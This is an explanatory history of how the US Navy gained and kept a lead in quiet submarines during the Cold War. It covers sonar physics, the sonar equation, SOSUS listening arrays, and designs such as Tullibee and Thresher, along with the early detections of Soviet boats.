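# The American lead in quiet submarines during the Cold War, and how spying and illegal exports helped to narrow it

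## How submarines are heard, and what quietness is worth

From about 1960 to 1980, American nuclear-powered submarines were far quieter than Soviet ones. The US Navy could follow Soviet submarines across whole oceans by their sound, partly with SOSUS, its network of listening arrays on the sea floor. By the mid-1980s the newest Soviet boats had come close to parity. By then, a spy ring run by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had sold Moscow the key lists (the secret daily settings) of American naval cipher machines. Two companies, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway, had also broken export controls to supply the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machines for cutting quieter propellers. How much the spying and the exports sped up a change that Soviet engineers were also working towards is still disputed. Part of the dispute is about the physics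 of what makes a submarine audible and how much safer a given amount of quieting makes it.

Sound matters so much under water because it can cross an ocean, while the sea stops nearly everything else. According to a US naval weapons textbook on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), light penetrates tens of metres, radio waves of very low frequency about 10 metres, and higher frequencies only millimetres. A submarine also disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance fades with the cube of distance, so a searcher has to come within several hundred metres to notice it.

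A navy can use sound to find a target in two ways. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance to the target but also reveals where the sender is to anyone in earshot. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't give the listener away, but on its own it gives only the target's direction. Submarines therefore listen most of the time and keep active sonar for special moments, such as the last check before firing a torpedo, according to *Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea?* (Miasnikov, 1994), a physicist's estimate of how far away a submarine can be heard.

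### Decibels

Engineers measure loudness in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. Each increase of 10 dB multiplies a sound's intensity, the power crossing each square metre, by ten. An increase of 20 dB is therefore a factor of a hundred, and 3 dB is roughly a doubling, so two 30 dB sounds together make 33 dB. A vessel's source level is its loudness in decibels, adjusted to a standard distance of one metre.

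A decibel figure compares a sound with a reference level, and the reference used in water differs from the one used in air, so a submarine at 140 dB is far quieter than a jet engine at 140 dB. Russian and American conventions also differ. Miasnikov warns in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* that they give figures about 27 dB apart for the same boat. Comparing a Russian figure with an American one without converting it would make the Russian boat look some 500 times quieter than it was.

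Submarines' real noise levels are among the best-kept secrets of the trade, according to the naval writer Papangelopoulos (2018), and any published figure for a Cold War nuclear submarine is an estimate. For low frequencies, Miasnikov used round numbers of 140 dB for a noisy submarine, 120 dB for a quiet one and 100 dB for a very quiet one. He based these on published data for Second World War submarines, whose levels fall between 120 and 140 dB at 6 to 10 knots. On his scale, the sound of a noisy submarine is 10,000 times as intense as that of a very quiet one.

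### Where the noise comes from

*The Third Battle* (Cote, 2003), a history of the American effort against Soviet submarines, describes two kinds of sound that a submarine makes. Broadband noise covers a continuous range of frequencies and comes mostly from the propeller and from water flowing over the hull. Tonals are steady sounds at single frequencies that stand out above the broadband noise. They come from rotating parts such as pumps, generators and gears, whose vibration passes through the hull into the water.

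Generators, for example, produce what Miasnikov describes as the most characteristic line in the spectrum, at 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) on Russian submarines and 60 Hz on American ones, so the hum alone was a clue to a boat's nationality. The first nuclear submarines also produced multiples of these frequencies, and specialists reported detecting as many as five. A navy with good recordings can identify a particular submarine by its whole set of lines, which differs from boat to boat.

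Propellers also produce tonals. The hull, fin and rudders disturb the water in which the blades turn, and each blade gets a small kick whenever it passes through the same patch of disturbed flow. The kicks come at the blade rate, which is the number of blades times the turns per second. A propeller with seven blades at 120 turns a minute makes two turns a second, so its blade rate is 7 × 2 = 14 Hz. A listener who knows the number of blades can divide the blade rate by it to get the shaft speed, and from that make a fair guess at the boat's speed. Further peaks appear at multiples of the blade rate (28 and 42 Hz in this case), as in the spectrum that Kongsberg Maritime's *Noise by cavitating tip vortex* reproduces. Propeller tonals are hard to suppress, and Miasnikov writes that they can carry for several thousand kilometres.

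When a propeller turns fast enough, it begins to cavitate, which makes a much louder noise. The pressure behind the fast-moving blades drops so low that the water turns to vapour without any heating, and the bubbles drift into higher pressure and collapse with a continuous hiss. Cavitation starts at the blade tips, which move fastest, and spreads inwards as the speed rises. Diving deeper delays it, because the weight of the water above keeps bubbles from forming. The textbook's rule is that the square of the turning speed at which cavitation starts is proportional to depth, so a propeller that starts to cavitate at 50 turns a minute at 15 feet can reach 100 turns at 60 feet before cavitating. Blade shape also helps, but the blades must be cut precisely. Papangelopoulos gives the example of the German Type 212A, whose seven swept-back blades and carefully shaped trailing edges reduce its noise.

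Submarines get louder as they speed up, even without cavitation, so a source level means little unless the speed is also given. Miasnikov says flow noise rises with the sixth power of speed, or 18 dB for every doubling, while Papangelopoulos uses the fifth power, or 15 dB. Miasnikov estimates that a boat moving at 4 knots becomes 5 to 10 dB louder at 8 knots, the usual upper limit on patrol, and 15 to 20 dB louder at about 15 knots, the speed of a long transit.

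### The passive sonar equation

Whether anyone hears the boat comes down to a sum. Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *SONAR Equation*, a page on a teaching site for ocean acoustics, gives it in this form:

SNR = SL − TL − (NL − AG)

SL is the source level of the target. TL, the transmission loss, is what the sound loses on its way. NL is the noise at the receiver, from the sea and from the listener's own vessel, and AG, the array gain, is the reduction in that noise which the receiver achieves by listening in one direction at a time. What remains is the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. All the terms are in decibels, so multiplication becomes addition. Detection requires

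SL − TL − (NL − AG) ≥ DT

where DT is the detection threshold, which engineers usually define as the level at which an operator notices the target half the time. In words: the loudness of the target, less what the journey takes away, less the noise that the array cannot shut out, has to reach the minimum an operator can work with.

A navy can hear farther by improving its array, which has to be large to locate low-frequency sound. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in the sea, so at 50 Hz one wave is 30 metres long, and a receiver has to be many times that size to tell one direction from another. A receiver that large does not fit in a submarine's bow, but it can be laid on the sea floor, where SOSUS arrays were 1,000 feet long.

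Narrowband processing is another way to reduce the noise that competes with a submarine's sound. Sea noise spreads over all frequencies, while a tonal concentrates its energy in a band that Miasnikov puts at 1 Hz or less. If the sea produces 75 dB of noise in every 1 Hz slice, a receiver open to a band 100 Hz wide takes in 95 dB. When the sound is filtered into 1 Hz slices, the tonal competes with only 75 dB, a gain of 20 dB with the same array. Averaging over time also helps, as Cote explains, because random noise in a slice settles to a steady level, and a slice that contains a tonal settles a little higher. The method works only if there are tonals to find, so a builder who silences the pumps and gears removes much of its benefit.

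This example of the equation is invented, but its figures are realistic. A noisy submarine radiates a tonal at 140 dB. Over 100 km the sound loses 80 dB, by a rule of thumb in FAS's *Sonar Propagation*, so 60 dB arrives. The noise in the slice is 75 dB, the level that Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Sonar Equation Example* assumes near Hawaii, where most of it comes from shipping. At a single hydrophone (an underwater microphone), the signal is 15 dB below the noise and can't be heard. An array with a gain of 20 dB raises it to 5 dB above the noise. If 5 dB is the threshold, the operator can just detect the boat at 100 km.

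### What ten decibels buy

The effect of quieting on range depends on how quickly sound fades with distance. Near the source, sound spreads over a growing sphere, and the transmission loss in decibels is TL = 20 log r, with r in metres. Farther out, the surface and the bottom confine it, so it spreads over the side of a growing cylinder and the loss grows only as 10 log r. A tenfold increase in distance adds 20 dB of loss under spherical spreading and 10 dB under cylindrical spreading.

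Suppose a listener can just hear a submarine at 100 km, and its builders then make it 10 dB quieter. To still be heard, its sound must lose 10 dB less on the way to the listener. The range therefore shrinks by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 32 km, under spherical spreading, and by a factor of ten, to 10 km, under cylindrical spreading.

| Reduction in source level | Range, spherical spreading | Range, cylindrical spreading |
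|---|---|---|
| None | 100 km | 100 km |
| 10 dB | 32 km | 10 km |
| 20 dB | 10 km | 1 km |

The area a listener covers matters more to a searcher than the range. Making a submarine ten decibels quieter cuts that area to a tenth if sound spreads spherically and to a hundredth if it spreads cylindrically. A row of listeners across a strait would need about three times as many stations in the first case, or ten times as many in the second, to leave no gaps.

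Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Cylindrical vs. Spherical Spreading* calls both laws rough approximations. The 1 km in the corner of the table is the least reliable figure, because spreading is still spherical that close to the source. If spreading changes from spherical to cylindrical at 5 km, a common assumption for deep water, 20 dB of quieting leaves a range of about 2 km. That is still a drastic loss, because a fleet that could track the original boat from far away would find the quieter one only by chance.

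### Sound in deep water

Sound bends as it travels through the deep ocean, in a way that helps the listener. It travels more slowly in colder water, by about 3 metres a second for each degree Celsius, and faster under pressure, by 1.7 metres a second for each 100 metres of depth. Near the surface, the water cools quickly enough with depth that sound slows down. Deeper, the temperature levels off and the rising pressure speeds sound up. Sound is therefore slowest at a depth in between, which is 800 to 1,000 metres in the middle latitudes according to Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Sound Travel in the SOFAR Channel*. Sound always bends towards slower water, so a wave that leaves this depth at an angle of less than about 12 degrees curves back before it touches the surface or the bottom, then crosses that depth and curves back again.

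This is the deep sound channel, where the cylindrical spreading model is most accurate. Sound in the channel avoids the losses from bouncing off a rough surface or a muddy bottom, but it still loses energy to absorption, which turns sound into heat. Absorption grows roughly with the square of the frequency, so low frequencies lose little, with a loss at 75 Hz of 1.3 dB over 3,000 km. The sounds that survive an ocean crossing are therefore low-frequency ones, and a submarine's machinery and propeller produce their strongest tonals at those frequencies. In a wartime test that NOAA, the US ocean agency, describes, scientists with a hydrophone off Massachusetts picked up a sound from some 900 miles away.

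A submarine near the surface is outside the core of the channel, but some of its sound travels down, bends upward at depth and returns to the surface in a ring 50 to 60 km away. This ring is the first convergence zone, and further rings form at about the same spacing. Miasnikov puts the gain from convergence zones at 5 to 20 dB. The rings are only a few miles wide, and little sound reaches the shadow zones between them. A sonar operator may therefore hear a submarine clearly at 55 km and lose it as it comes closer.

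This means the ranges in the table are also simplified in another way, since gradual quieting can cause a sudden loss of contact. Suppose a boat's noise is 8 dB above the detection threshold in the first convergence zone. Making the boat 5 dB quieter doesn't change where a listener can detect it, but making it 10 dB quieter eliminates detection throughout that zone and leaves only the direct path, with a range of perhaps a few kilometres.

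### The listener's own noise

The NL in the equation includes the noise of the vessel carrying the sonar. Navies learned this in the First World War, when escort ships could hear submerged submarines several miles off but had to stop to do so, because their own noise drowned out the signal when they were under way (Cote 2000, an earlier version of *The Third Battle*).

Much the same machinery causes the noise that a submarine sends out and the noise that reaches its own sonar, so quieting it makes the boat both harder to hear and better at hearing others. If a boat lowers both kinds of noise by 10 dB, its opponent has 10 dB less to hear, and the boat can hear signals up to 10 dB fainter. If the two submarines started out equal, the gap between them is now as much as 20 dB. A submarine has what naval writers call an acoustic advantage when it can detect an opposing submarine before that submarine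 can detect it. When neither side can count on detecting the other first, there is acoustic parity.

Quieting a submarine makes it harder to hear and also improves its own sonar's hearing, but the second benefit runs out sooner. Suppose a boat's own noise at its sonar is 85 dB and the sea's is 75 dB, for a total of 85.4 dB. Quieting the boat by 10 dB lowers the total to 78 dB, a gain in hearing of more than 7 dB. Quieting it by another 10 dB lowers the total only to 75.4 dB, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from the sea. Further quieting still helps the boat hide but hardly helps it hear. A navy far ahead in quieting can therefore lose its advantage even if its own boats get no noisier. The noise of the sea already limits its sonar, and every decibel the other side removes shortens the range at which it can hear their boats.

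### Hunters and missile carriers

Attack submarines hunt ships and other submarines, while ballistic missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden. A diesel-electric submarine is loud when it runs its engines near the surface and very quiet on its batteries. Both attack and missile submarines came to run on nuclear power, which removed the need to come up for air. But Cote points out that early nuclear submarines were loud all the time, because the pumps that cool the reactor could not stop and the gears between turbine and propeller added strong tones. Designers later dealt with much of this noise by rafting, which means mounting machinery on a flexible platform inside the hull.

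Finding a missile submarine matters more than finding any other warship, because nuclear deterrence rests on the belief that a country struck first could still strike back. Miasnikov writes that strategists widely regard missiles at sea as the force that would survive even a surprise attack, because their locations are not known, unlike those of silos and runways. An attack submarine that can trail a missile submarine unheard undermines confidence that the country could strike back, because, if ordered, it could sink the missile submarine before it launched.

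Nobody could shoot down a missile launched from the sea, so by the start of the Kennedy administration, as Cote documents, US policy treated the ability to attack submarines before they fired as the main protection for American cities. For Moscow, the same ability was a threat to its power to retaliate. Critics of such hunting worry that a government that expects to lose its missile submarines early has a reason to use them early. But to disarm a fleet, the hunters would have to track every boat on patrol at once, for weeks, without giving themselves away, and Miasnikov treats detection range only as a necessary condition for doing this. It is, however, the condition that quieting changes most. A hunter can trail a 140 dB boat from a comfortable distance, but it would have to follow a 100 dB boat so closely that it risked discovery or collision.

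## 1945 to the early 1960s: how the United States gained the lead

The American lead in quiet submarines began as a response to a German diesel submarine, the Type XXI, which Germany was deploying at the end of the Second World War. It had a larger battery, a hull shaped for speed under water, and a snorkel, a breathing tube that let the diesel engines run while the boat stayed just below the surface. According to Cote, the new German technology undermined three methods the Allies had used to find and track submarines. Allied aircraft had used radar to find submarines on the surface, but the head of a snorkel was a very small radar target. Escort ships had tracked submerged boats with active sonar, but the Type XXI was fast enough to escape after an attack. Allied stations had also located submarines by their radio messages, but a new German transmitter compressed each message into a burst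 that was hard to locate.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all obtained Type XXIs. In 1946 US naval intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 300 boats of this standard by 1950, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the head of the Navy, considered defence against submarines as important as defence against atomic attack. The Soviet Union didn't build such a fleet. In 1948 its only submarines with snorkels were captured German ones, according to the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submariners. From 1949 to 1958 the Soviet Navy commissioned 21 boats of the Zulu class (the class names are Western ones), which matched the Type XXI. It also commissioned 236 of the smaller Whiskey class, which suited coastal waters better and at first had no snorkel. The US Navy therefore had several years to experiment while the threat was still mostly a forecast.

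### Submarines that listen for submarines

The Navy put part of its effort into improving its old detection methods. By 1950 a large new airborne radar had restored much of the detection range lost to the snorkel, and a new active sonar could track faster targets. But the scientists of Project Hartwell, a study the Navy commissioned that summer, thought radar would fail in the long run because the Soviets could camouflage a snorkel with a moderately determined effort.

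Early post-war exercises had already suggested another method, which was to listen for snorkelling submarines from a second submarine. A snorkelling boat was very loud because all its machinery noise went into the water, whereas a surface ship sends some into the air. It also had to make about 8 knots to finish a long transit in a reasonable time, and at that speed, so near the surface, its propeller cavitated. The listening submarine hovered on its battery and made almost no noise. In the late 1940s, ordinary wartime boats waiting in this way heard snorkellers at 10 to 15 miles.

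In 1949 the submarine force made this work official as Project Kayo and assigned a new unit, Submarine Development Group 2, to learn how submarines could find and destroy other submarines. Three small diesel boats built for the purpose joined the group in 1952, each with a large low-frequency array in the bow. That year the first of them, USS K-1, detected a snorkelling submarine off Bermuda at 30 miles, in the first convergence zone. K-1's captain was used to ranges of 4,000 to 10,000 yards, or two to five nautical miles. Cote quotes his recollection of keeping the crew at battle stations for five hours because he expected the target to pass at any minute.

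With ranges like that, a line of submarines could watch a strait. Soviet boats from the northern bases had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the Atlantic, and American boats stationed one or two convergence zones apart could form a barrier across them. The barrier would still need a great many boats. The Navy had designed K-1 to be simple enough to mass-produce once a war began, but that plan no longer made sense when Soviet submarines might carry nuclear weapons on the first day. In the meantime, the Navy converted wartime boats to hunt submarines. Ten such boats formed a barrier off Newfoundland as late as October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

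The speed of this change is hard to explain. Cote and Sapolsky, two political scientists who studied it for the Navy, point out that theories of military innovation usually credit pressure from politicians, rivalry between the armed services or a long struggle within one of them. They found little sign of political pressure at the outset. The Navy had few rivals because it had anti-submarine warfare largely to itself, and the shift was well under way by 1950, too soon for a long internal struggle to have caused it. Money was not the cause either, since the Navy obtained funding for K-1, its sisters and the first nuclear submarine in the lean years before the Korean War.

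### SOSUS

SOSUS used far longer arrays than the ones Kayo put in submarines, and laid them on the sea floor. The oceanographers Maurice Ewing and J. Lamar Worzel had shown how far sound could travel in the deep sound channel by setting off four-pound charges of TNT at about 4,000 feet. In 1948 they estimated that such a signal could probably be heard 10,000 miles away. The Navy built a few stations to locate airmen lost at sea, who would drop small charges of this kind. No airman ever used the system, but the hydrophones proved useful for research. In 1949, according to the US Navy's *Origins of SOSUS*, the Naval Research Laboratory heard submarines through hydrophones off Point Sur, California, first at 10 to 15 nautical miles and by the end of the year at several hundred.

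The other half of the idea came from speech research. In 1946 Glenn Camp, an analyst on the Navy staff, reported that diesel submarines gave off distinct low-frequency tonals. He suggested identifying them with a machine that Ralph Potter of Bell Telephone Laboratories had built to turn speech into a visible pattern. Nobody took up his suggestion for four years. Then Submarine Development Group 2 recorded submarine sounds between 25 and 200 Hz, with peaks at 100 Hz, and researchers at Woods Hole, the oceanographic centre in Massachusetts, found the tonals steady enough for much narrower filters. Hartwell's report in the autumn of 1950 recommended narrowband processing in real time as the most promising way to detect submarines. In October Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Laboratories, offered his company's services to the head of the Navy. His engineers were already adapting Potter's machine,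 and a $1 million research contract followed within weeks.

Bell's first analyser, delivered in May 1951, split the incoming sound into slices 1.5 Hz wide and printed them on paper as a chart of frequency against time, where a tonal appeared as a line. Tests with a few hydrophones in the busy, shallow water off Sandy Hook, New Jersey, showed that the principle worked. The engineers began the next trials, at Eleuthera in the Bahamas, with six hydrophones, three of them in only 40 feet of water. Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *The Cold War* dates the laying of the first full-size array there to January 1952. It had 40 hydrophones in a line 1,000 feet long, at a depth of 1,440 feet.

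The array's length suited the sounds the Navy wanted to detect. Frederick Hunt, a Harvard acoustician, had proposed arrays at least 20 wavelengths long. At 100 Hz the wavelength is 15 metres, so 20 wavelengths are 300 metres, or about 1,000 feet. Hunt wanted the arrays to stand upright, but the engineers laid theirs along the bottom, where a line of hydrophones can separate sounds by compass direction. Adding the signals from 40 hydrophones also improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 log 40, or 16 dB, if the noise at each hydrophone is unrelated to the noise at the others.

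On 29 April 1952 a party of admirals came to Eleuthera to watch an American submarine appear on the charts. The submarine had been ordered to sail away and turn in a square every 25 miles, so that the observers could check what they saw. The admirals were convinced before it had finished, and left for Washington. The Navy ordered six stations in June, and by September it wanted nine.

In the early experiments, which were against surface ships, the arrays could detect the broadband noise of cavitating propellers at about 100 miles. Once the Navy added narrowband processing, Cote writes, the same arrays could sometimes pick up sounds from across an entire ocean basin. A rough calculation shows how this was possible. If noise is spread evenly across the 175 Hz band where submarine sounds had been found, a slice 1.5 Hz wide contains less than a hundredth of it, so the noise masking a tonal falls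 by 21 dB. That multiplies the tonal's detection range by about 11 under spherical spreading and by more than 100 under cylindrical spreading, as long as the tonal is strong and the path lies in deep water.

The network was built quickly, with one or two mishaps. In the summer of 1954 a cable ship laid the array off Grand Turk in a crack on an underwater mountain. The depth sounders of the day couldn't show the crack, and the Navy had to abandon the array. The first shore station, in Puerto Rico, opened that autumn. The Navy's own history dates the start of its operation to November, while Castillo, Holdzkom and Smock, in *SOSUS/IUSS*, a log compiled by former members of the system, date its full operation to February 1955. By 1958 arrays covered the Atlantic and Pacific coasts of the United States and the waters off Hawaii. The cables could not run more than 150 miles, so each station had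 to be where the edge of the continental shelf came close to land.

SOSUS could locate a submarine only roughly. One array gave a direction, and two or more gave an area where their directions crossed. That area grew with distance, so an aircraft might have to search a very large stretch of ocean. False alarms were also common, and aircraft crews spent much of their time chasing merchant ships and sea life. Operators attributed one puzzling sound to a "Jezebel Monster", after the project's code name, until it proved to be the calls of blue and fin whales.

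### Nautilus and the noise of a reactor

In 1949, before SOSUS existed, the Navy decided to develop a nuclear reactor for submarines. Submariners wanted it for safety from attack, because a boat that never needed air would never have to show itself. They gave little weight to hunting other submarines. The result, USS Nautilus, first met the fleet's anti-submarine forces in exercises in 1955. Running at 24 knots, it made simulated attacks on 16 ships. It once detected an aircraft carrier steaming almost directly away at 20 knots, chased it for 219 nautical miles in a little over ten hours and reached an attacking position. Sixteen hours later and 240 miles away, it made a simulated attack on a destroyer.

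Nautilus had no snorkel for radar to detect, and it moved too fast for active sonars to keep their beams on it. It could also outrun the Navy's homing torpedoes, which were designed for use against a snorkelling boat doing no more than 8 knots. In Cote's judgement, it undid almost all the progress of the previous ten years, and the Soviet Union was bound to have boats like it eventually.

Passive sonar was the remaining way to detect Nautilus, which was loud. Its cooling pumps ran constantly, so it had no quiet periods like those of a diesel boat on its battery. Its steam turbines turned much faster than a propeller should, so it also needed reduction gears, whose teeth meshed at a steady rate and produced strong tones. Much of this noise was at low frequencies.

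The SOSUS stations had few Soviet submarines to listen to, and they heard the noise of American ones better than anyone. Rule (2015), a naval intelligence analyst who began his career at the Eleuthera station in 1959, argues in *The SOSUS System A Personal Perspective of the Early Years* that the network's greatest service before 1962 was to expose how loud American nuclear submarines were. Submariners disliked this exposure, although the findings were kept secret. They also assumed that if their own navy could hear them across an ocean, the Soviet Navy could too. Rule writes that this assumption was quite wrong, but that it gave quieting a higher priority than it would otherwise have had. He writes from the SOSUS side, and the submarine force also wanted quiet boats because its sonar worked best from a quiet hull. Still, his account is a plausible explanation of why the Navy spent so much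 on hiding its submarines from a Soviet Navy that could barely hear them.

### Nobska

In the summer of 1956 the Navy gathered scientists and officers at Woods Hole to consider what nuclear submarines meant for anti-submarine warfare. The study, Project Nobska, reported in December that until nuclear plants could be made quiet, they were not necessarily the best engines for a submarine. Any quiet system that needed no air and had reasonable endurance could be a strong competitor. The report called the submarine an excellent platform for sonar, limited mainly by its own noise. It therefore proposed that the first experimental boat make quietness "an over-riding consideration". It also recommended boats that were cheap and easy to build, because the anti-submarine barriers would need many of them.

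Nobska's other main recommendation was to develop nuclear torpedoes and, later, nuclear depth charges carried by rocket, because no torpedo in service could reliably catch a fast nuclear submarine. During this discussion, on 18 July, the physicist Edward Teller argued that a much lighter one-megaton warhead was feasible within five years. Someone asked whether that could apply to the Navy's planned ballistic missile, and he replied, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" The missile became Polaris, and the submarines that carried it had first claim on the yards that built nuclear boats, ahead of quiet attack submarines.

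### Tullibee: removing the source

The Navy tried two ways of quieting nuclear submarines at almost the same time. The first was to leave out the reduction gears, whose tones had made earlier nuclear submarines easy for SOSUS to detect at extreme range. In USS Tullibee, which entered service in 1960, the steam turbine drove a generator that powered an electric motor, which turned the propeller. An electric motor can run as slowly as a propeller needs to, so the boat needed no gears.

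The design made Tullibee slow. It had the smallest reactor then feasible and 2,500 horsepower, a sixth of the power of the Skipjack class, the fast attack submarines of the late 1950s that reputedly passed 30 knots. Cote says Tullibee could barely make 20 knots, and other published figures are nearer 15. It was small, at about 2,600 tons submerged, and was meant to be cheap enough for the Navy to buy as many boats of its kind as the barriers needed. It had a large passive array wrapped around a spherical active sonar, and Cote considers the boat unmatched at hunting submarines. But it was too slow to do much else. Almost as soon as the Navy had decided to build Tullibee, it decided against specialised submarines, and it built no more like it.

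### Thresher: isolating the source

The second way was to keep the noisy machinery and stop its vibration from reaching the water. USS Thresher, commissioned in August 1961, did this by rafting, which meant mounting its turbines and gears together on one platform. The designers also kept the power of the Skipjacks, so that one boat could combine much of their speed with Tullibee's ability to hunt submarines.

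Rafting works because a heavy mass on soft springs hardly responds to fast shaking. In the simplest model, without friction, the share of a vibrating force that gets through the springs is

1 / ((f / f₀)² − 1)

where f is the frequency of the vibration and f₀ is the frequency at which the raft would bounce on its springs if someone pushed it and let go. The formula applies when f is higher than f₀. Take a raft that bounces at 5 Hz and a pump that vibrates at 50 Hz. The ratio is 10, so one ninety-ninth of the force gets through, a reduction of 40 dB. Real rafts do less well than this, because the platform and the hull both bend. The benefit also shrinks as the frequency falls towards f₀, and a raft does nothing for the propeller, which makes its noise directly in the water.

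Any rigid connection between the raft and the hull carries vibration around the springs, so every pipe that crosses the gap has to be flexible, including those that bring in seawater. Thresher could operate at 1,300 feet, compared with 750 for earlier American boats, and at 1,300 feet the seawater pipes have to withstand about 40 times atmospheric pressure. Cote calls the engineering problems fiendish.

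The raft also took up room. According to the Naval Submarine League's *Subguide*, Thresher's hull was two feet wider than a Skipjack's and had a much longer middle section, and with the same reactor, the larger boat was several knots slower. Thresher displaced 4,300 tons submerged, about two-thirds more than Tullibee, according to the official figures in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Thresher II (SSN-593)*. It cost more than its predecessors, partly because of its size and partly because of the quieting work. Thresher went into the yard in July 1962 for what should have been six months but stayed longer, mainly because of further work to quiet its machinery, according to the US Navy's *USS Thresher SSN 593 3 August 1961 10 April 1963*.

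Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep dive just after leaving the shipyard, killing all 129 people aboard. The Naval Submarine League blames an apparent piping failure and reactor shutdown, and does not connect either with the raft. Safety changes delayed the rest of the class, which the Navy renamed after its second boat, Permit. The Navy kept the design, and Cote traces all later American submarine classes to it.

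This gave Thresher a large acoustic advantage over earlier American boats and over the first Soviet nuclear submarines, which were entering service at the same time. The three Soviet classes were the Hotels, which carried ballistic missiles, the Echos, which carried cruise missiles, and the Novembers, which were attack submarines. Soviet designers had favored speed, some of which Thresher's designers had just given up. By Rule's figures, a November had 37,000 horsepower, against 15,000 for Nautilus.

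Thresher's sonar detected low-frequency broadband noise and could pick up a target in the convergence zones. It did this without narrowband processing, which did not become standard equipment in American submarines until much later in the 1960s. The designers expected Thresher to hear an enemy long before the enemy heard it, so they gave it only four torpedo tubes, while earlier American combat submarines had usually had at least six in the bow alone. Quietness also had to make up for a poor torpedo. A torpedo generally needs to be one and a half times as fast as its target, so a 45-knot torpedo is needed against a 30-knot submarine. The Navy's standard torpedo, the Mark 37, made 26 knots, and the Navy had nothing that could make 45 knots until 1972. Until then, a captain could use a nuclear weapon, or creep unheard into a position from which even a slow torpedo would arrive before the target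 could escape.

### First detections

In 1961 SOSUS tracked USS George Washington from the western Atlantic to the United Kingdom, according to the log by Castillo and colleagues. George Washington, in commission since the end of 1959, was the first nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine and was meant to stay hidden. The tracking showed that the network worked, but it also gave the submarine force reason to worry that its boats could be heard. The SOSUS operators did, however, have the advantage of knowing what an American submarine sounded like.

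On 6 July 1962 the station on Barbados reported a Soviet nuclear submarine. The sound came from a bearing of 027 degrees, a little east of north, and lasted several hours, while the vessel travelled at 21 to 24 knots. A line from Barbados on that bearing passes between Iceland and the Faroe Islands, about 3,000 nautical miles away, so the boat was crossing the Greenland-Iceland-UK gap. The evaluation centre in Norfolk, Virginia, accepted the report, but the office in New York that had the final word rejected it and attributed the sound to the twin turbines of a US Navy oil tanker.

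The case stayed closed until 1964, when, according to Rule (2012) in *Faulty Intelligence Nearly "Sank" SOSUS During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, someone at the Office of Naval Intelligence came across a patrol report from a British submarine, HMS Oberon. A few hours after Barbados lost contact, on the same day, Oberon had heard a Soviet nuclear submarine doing 24 knots near 60 degrees north. The watch on Barbados had correctly recognised, from the other side of an ocean, a type of vessel that SOSUS had never detected before.

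SOSUS had more trouble with diesel submarines. During the missile crisis of October 1962, the Navy knew from other intelligence that Soviet boats were west of Bermuda, and could not understand why SOSUS was not detecting them. The sounds were reaching the arrays, but the analysts didn't know what to look for. Nearly all their recordings of Soviet diesel submarines were of boats running on the surface with two propellers, when engine noise was the easiest part to hear. The boats near Cuba were snorkelling on a single outer propeller to save fuel. They had to hold the rudder over to stay straight, which disturbed the water and made the propeller cavitate heavily, and the cavitation dominated the sound. Navy schools had also been teaching analysts, as late as 1961, to expect the wrong type of engine.

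The American blockade of Cuba happened to help by reducing merchant traffic, which left a few sounds that no one could explain. On 26 October the Navy sent an aircraft to check one that the Grand Turk station had reported. The crew saw a snorkel mast, dropped a hydrophone buoy and heard the same sound. In 1963 and 1964 a station in Norway added more than 20 recordings of Soviet diesel boats going out or coming home, and the analysts finally had examples of the sounds they were supposed to find. They then reviewed some 30 contacts from 1955 to 1962 that SOSUS had reported as possible Soviet diesel submarines, and judged one of them to be real.

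## The early 1960s to the late 1970s: how the lead was kept

By 1962 the US Navy had quiet submarines and a listening network that could pick up loud ones from the far side of an ocean. But a detection that appeared as a line on a paper chart in Barbados was not enough for an American crew to follow a Soviet submarine or, in a war, sink it. Over the next few years the Navy worked out how to use these detections to put its crews in a position to do both.

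### Barriers

Under the plans of the 1950s, American submarines would have watched the gaps on the Soviet route to the Atlantic, spaced at twice their sonar range so that nothing could pass undetected. In a gap 600 miles wide, submarines with a sonar range of 30 miles would have had to fill ten stations around the clock. The Navy couldn't spare that many in peacetime, so it planned to form the barriers when it had warning of a Soviet move. But the barriers were one of its main sources of warning. In October 1962 the Navy formed its barrier off Newfoundland only after the blockade of Cuba had begun, and the barrier missed the five Soviet submarines that had gone south, as Cote recounts.

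The SOSUS arrays operated all year round, and because they made the first detection, a barrier needed only enough aircraft and submarines to follow up their detections. The Navy therefore extended the network toward Soviet waters. An array off Andøya in northern Norway covered the entrance to the Norwegian Sea from 1964, and a station at Keflavik in Iceland followed in 1966 as part of a barrier across the Greenland-Iceland-UK gap. The network had 22 stations by 1974, and unclassified accounts from 1981 listed 36, as far apart as Turkey and Guam.

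Aircraft checking a SOSUS contact dropped buoys with hydrophones, which radioed what they picked up to the crew. Since the late 1950s, crews had used buoys with narrowband processing, which detected submarines tens of miles away, and occasionally hundreds. But these buoys listened in all directions at once, so the crew knew a submarine was in the area but not in which direction. The existing method of finding its direction relied on broadband noise, which didn't carry nearly as far. In 1964 Vice Admiral Charles Martell, the Navy's new chief adviser on anti-submarine warfare, gave priority to a buoy called DIFAR, which could take a bearing on a tonal. A crew could then drop several buoys, see where the bearings crossed and fly there.

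### A library of sounds

The crews and analysts also had to know what they were listening for. In the 1960s even the best computers could follow only a limited number of frequencies at once, so an operator who already knew the frequencies of a submarine's tonals had a large advantage. American submarines collected this knowledge by going close to Soviet boats and recording them. From the late 1960s they often used a towed array, a line of hydrophones trailed far behind the submarine, away from its noise. The recordings formed a library of each boat's characteristic sound, or signature. In 1965, when China was about to send a missile submarine of the Soviet Golf class to sea, American officials wanted to know whether SOSUS could tell it from the Soviet Golfs.

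The Navy also used the library for planning. The loudness of a target is one term of the sonar equation, so the Navy needed to know it to predict detection ranges, and needed those ranges to work out how many boats or aircraft a barrier required.

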